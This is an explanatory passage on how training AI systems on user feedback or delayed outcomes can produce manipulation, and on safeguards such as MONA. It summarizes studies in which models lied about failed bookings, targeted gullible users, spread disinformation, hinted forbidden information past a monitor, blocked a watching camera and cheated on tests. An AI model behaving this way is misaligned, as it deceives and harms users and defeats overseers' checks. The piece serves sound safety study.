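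Rewarding only immediate results seems like an easy way to prevent this, because the system would then gain nothing from influencing its future users. Krueger and colleagues tested the idea with a game in which an agent's reward depends on its current and previous moves.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, so an agent trained only on immediate rewards should defect. Over many rounds, though, always cooperating earns 0 per round, while always defecting earns −0.5.

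Agents trained by a standard method on immediate rewards almost always defected, as intended. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though each still trained only on its immediate reward.

A company can build an outer loop without meaning to. If the billing company trains ten versions on same-day ratings and each month keeps the ones with the best renewal rates, it selects for long-term effects, including effects on who remains a customer.

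Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Its users became more interested in whatever topic they saw at the top of the page, and came back less often if they disliked it. In 20 trials, adding an outer training loop made the recommendations accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The researchers had designed the users to change, so the experiment shows only that the training method can make the change larger.

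One remedy was to keep moving each agent to a different copy of the environment, so that any changes it made would benefit another agent. This largely worked in the game but not in the news simulation.

### What changed preferences cost users

A later simulation, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), measured how much such changes harmed users. The simulated users gradually adopted tastes that the recommended content could easily satisfy. Some tastes also made their choices more predictable, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards those tastes.

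The researchers scored each recommender's choices by users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| What the recommender maximized | Score by tastes at the time | Score by initial tastes | Score by tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
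| All three scores over the long term | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

A company that looked only at engagement would choose the second recommender, which scored 31% higher than the first. But its value to users was slightly negative when judged by their initial tastes. Rewarding all three scores largely solved this problem but reduced engagement by 30%.

A real company can't observe users' tastes and would have to infer them from past choices. When Carroll and colleagues did this, they estimated that the long-term recommender scored 1.28 by users' initial tastes, but its true score was −0.08. The estimates missed much of the harm, although they still ranked the recommender with the broader reward higher overall.

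The researchers chose a setting in which changing people's tastes would increase the reward, and they acknowledge that real settings may differ. Their remedy also penalizes changes that people would welcome. For example, a tutoring agent may need to change its students' interests to teach them well.

### Models that found the susceptible users

Chatbots can learn to influence particular people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in four settings, where users wanted emotional support, a travel booking, advice on a risky decision, or answers to political questions.

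In the booking setting, the tool failed and users could not see the error. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although the model had previously behaved well in almost every case.

Most real people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit, so the researchers also tried versions of the emotional-support setting in which only some users did. When 2% of users rewarded this behavior, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The descriptions hinted that these users were gullible or dependent, but the result also held without that hint.

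Averages can hide harm to a small group of customers. If complaints rise from 5% to 15% among 2% of customers, the overall rate rises only from 5% to 5.2%, and an A/B test would need about 190,000 customers per group to detect the change. If the company could identify the affected customers, a couple of hundred of them per group would be enough.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also did not detect the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original.

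Williams and colleagues tried adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data. This did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. They also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about bookings but became better at talking people out of booking, which is harder to detect.

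### When the model can't tell users apart

A model can target susceptible users only if it can tell them apart from other users. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied the case where it can't in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to comfort simulated users, using each user's emotional reaction as the reward. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied their share from 0% to 50%.

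They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers judge whether the writer behaved badly. The original model sided with 34% of the writers whom readers had found at fault. Training without validation-seekers hardly changed this share, but each ten-percentage-point increase in their proportion raised it by three to four percentage points.

Asking for honesty barely helped. The model's support for writers at fault rose by 13 points when they made no request and by 11 points when they asked it to tell them if they were wrong. It also sided more often with writers who had done nothing wrong, so it still distinguished between the two groups about as well as before.

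When users stated their goals during training, the model mostly favoured those who asked for validation, much as in the earlier study. Learning what each user wants could therefore protect the other users, but *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that personalized systems might gradually shift users' preferences in commercially valuable directions.

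### Moloch's Bargain

Competition can have similar effects. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win sales, votes or attention. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign messages from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Another AI model played 20 people who chose between two messages and explained their choice. Training favoured the more popular message, and in one version the model also learned to predict the explanations. These are some of the results for that version, each from 1,024 new products, candidates or articles:

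| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Type of falsehood | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou emphasize relative increases. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose 189%, from about 17 false posts to 49, which is too large an increase to be chance. The number of Llama's sales pitches containing misrepresentation rose 14%, from about 23 to 27, which chance could easily explain. In the abstract, they also pair that 14% with a 6.3% gain in sales, although the two figures come from different training methods.

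Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure that the paper highlights, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was Llama on social media, where it became more accurate. When the researchers described the simulated audience by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography, misrepresentation and populist language still rose, but election disinformation did not change on average.

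In one check of the sales results, people preferred the trained Llama's text in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), about the same rate as the simulated buyers. They judged only which text would make them more likely to buy, and never received a product that didn't match its description.

### What the simulations leave out

All the users whose reactions trained these systems were simulated. The experiments therefore show what training can produce when a reward has a certain flaw, but not how often real rewards have that flaw or how real people would respond. Real users can check a claim, complain or leave. OpenAI's GPT-4o update is some evidence that real users' ratings can also encourage flattery.

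The chatbot experiments also rewarded reactions within a conversation, and El and Zou rewarded an immediate choice. Rewarding delayed outcomes would discourage some of the behaviour these studies found, because a traveller eventually finds out that they have no booking, and a buyer can return a misdescribed product. But a longer horizon gives a system more time to change what people want, which is why the long-term recommender performed worst when judged by users' initial tastes. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm, but their training was unstable at that length.

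A developer therefore can't avoid the problem by rewarding next month's engagement instead of today's. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) acknowledges that developers could use simulated rewards to encourage addictive behaviour, and aims for long-term satisfaction instead. Whether that is safer depends on whether the satisfaction measure can distinguish users who got what they wanted from users whose wants shifted toward what the system offers.

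### Losing an independent check

Suppose the billing agent learns to issue a temporary credit that expires after 45 days. On day 30 the account looks right and the customer is content, so the company counts the problem as settled and rewards the agent, even though the wrong charge will return on day 46.

Before the company trained the agent on the 30-day result, a rise in settled problems was good evidence that the agent was helping customers. After training, the rise could also mean that the agent had found a way to satisfy the definition without helping customers. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Testing the agent on new customers would not reveal this if the company used the same 30-day definition.

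A longer delay also means the agent can harm more people before anyone can know. If the company handles 1,000 billing problems a week, more than 6,000 customers will have used the agent before the first credit expires. If a harm appears only at a yearly renewal, 52,000 will have used it. The company can reduce these numbers by releasing each version to a small share of customers first, but rare harms will then take longer to detect.

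### Safeguards and their costs

Each of these safeguards reduces some of the risks, and none of them is free.

| Safeguard | Risk it reduces | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep some outcomes for evaluation only | The reward rises without any real benefit | The agent can't learn from those outcomes, and they may arrive late |
| Guardrail metrics | The agent raises its reward by causing harm elsewhere | Somebody has to anticipate each harm, and rare harms need large samples |
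| Short reward horizons | Rewards are out of date, or the agent gains by changing its users | The agent learns what looks good now and may miss what works later |
| Review of the agent's methods | The agent gets good results through deception or pressure | Reviewers need time and skill, and may miss subtle methods |
| MONA, which rewards steps that an overseer expects to help | The agent learns a harmful plan that nobody understands | The agent also misses good plans that the overseer doesn't foresee |

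An outcome reserved for evaluation has to be a different kind of measure from the reward. The billing company could train on the 30-day result and reserve the day-90 charges for evaluation, which would reveal the expiring credit. It should also avoid using those charges to choose between versions of the agent month after month, because that selection would act as an outer training loop and make the charges another target.

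Guardrail metrics work better if the company calculates them separately for groups that are easier to harm, such as customers in debt. A short horizon does not always prevent gaming, since Cursor's Composer learned to game a reward that usually arrived within an hour.

Reviewers can judge how an agent got a result separately from the result itself. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques and, separately, whether people's beliefs and decisions change. Its experiments covered public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. The billing company could have staff read a sample of conversations without knowing the outcomes, so that a good result doesn't make a misleading promise look acceptable.

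The company should be careful about using the reviewers' verdicts as a reward, because in the travel-booking simulation, filtering out what a reviewer could recognize left the model with a subtler method.

### How MONA works

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, designed it to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, even when nobody can detect it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action that maximizes

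reward now + expected later rewards

With MONA, it maximizes

reward now + the overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or a model, and must not base the estimate on what happened afterwards.

In the billing example, ordinary training rewards the temporary credit on day 30. With MONA, a supervisor rates the credit when the agent issues it. A supervisor who notices the expiry date will give the credit a low rating, and one who overlooks the date will rate it about the same as a permanent correction. In either case, the agent has no reason to prefer the temporary credit.

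The researchers, at Google DeepMind, compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tests:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. Its measured reward was higher than with MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests.
- A language model summarized loan applications without a piece of information that it was not allowed to use, then decided on each application from the summary alone. With ordinary training, it learned to hint at the forbidden information in ways that a monitor missed. With MONA, its decisions did not depend on that information.
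- An agent in a simple grid world had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera and push in a second box for extra reward. With MONA, it pushed in one box.

The approval has to be independent of results. In the loan test, the researchers also tried basing the approval of each summary on how well a fixed copy of the model made decisions from it, and the hints came back. A supervisor who waited for the 30-day result before rating each step would similarly recreate ordinary training.

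*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines how the grid-world result depends on the overseer. In the original data, the agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes with ordinary training. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. The best resulting agent also never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. It was trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so a longer run might do much better.

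MONA does not prevent cheating in a single step. An agent could flatter a customer in one message or persuade the supervisor that a bad step is good. Farquhar and colleagues considered the method unnecessary for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still notice reward hacking and correct the reward.

Developers now have more cheating to correct. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that agents often cheat on the tests that check their work, sometimes even when instructed not to.

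### Outcomes or approval

The case for training on outcomes is that people are poor judges of what will work. Shoppers in the RLHS experiment rated two assistants almost equally before they learned which one had misled them. In the trial of AI job interviews in the Philippines, recruiters predicted that the AI would do worse, and it did better. An agent trained only on approval would learn such mistakes from its overseers, and its reward would not correct them.

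Supporters of approval can reply that shoppers are easier to fool than a supervisor who can look up the product, and that developers can correct a flawed reward only after they notice what the agent is doing. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant, and MONA would probably not have taught it that move. But in Go the reward is exactly what the developers want, so a strange strategy that wins is a good one. "Settled after 30 days" is only part of what a customer wants, so a strange strategy that achieves it, such as offering an expiring credit, may not be good.

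The choice therefore depends on how completely the outcome captures the purpose and how well the overseer can predict what will help. There are also options in between. Farquhar and colleagues rank the ways an overseer can form approval by how much they depend on results, from imagining finishing the task alone to watching what really happens. Simulated outcomes, like those in RLHS, are near the risky end, where approval depends most on results. They still offer some protection, since an agent can't earn a reward from a loophole that the simulator lacks.

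The existing experiments can't settle the dispute, because each tested the kind of error that its own method is meant to fix. The RLHS experiments covered misleading claims in short conversations, and the MONA experiments covered plans that need at least two steps. In a fairer comparison, evaluators would train one copy of an agent on 30-day outcomes and another on supervisors' approval, then randomly assign customers to the two copies. After six months, they would compare results that neither copy had been trained on, including results for the most vulnerable customers, and reviewers would examine how each copy had achieved them.

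If the agent trained on outcomes did better on those results, using methods that reviewers and customers accept, that would favour outcome training. If it did better only on the 30-day measure, or only by using methods that reviewers reject, the company would have good reason to prefer training on approval, even if that meant settling fewer problems.
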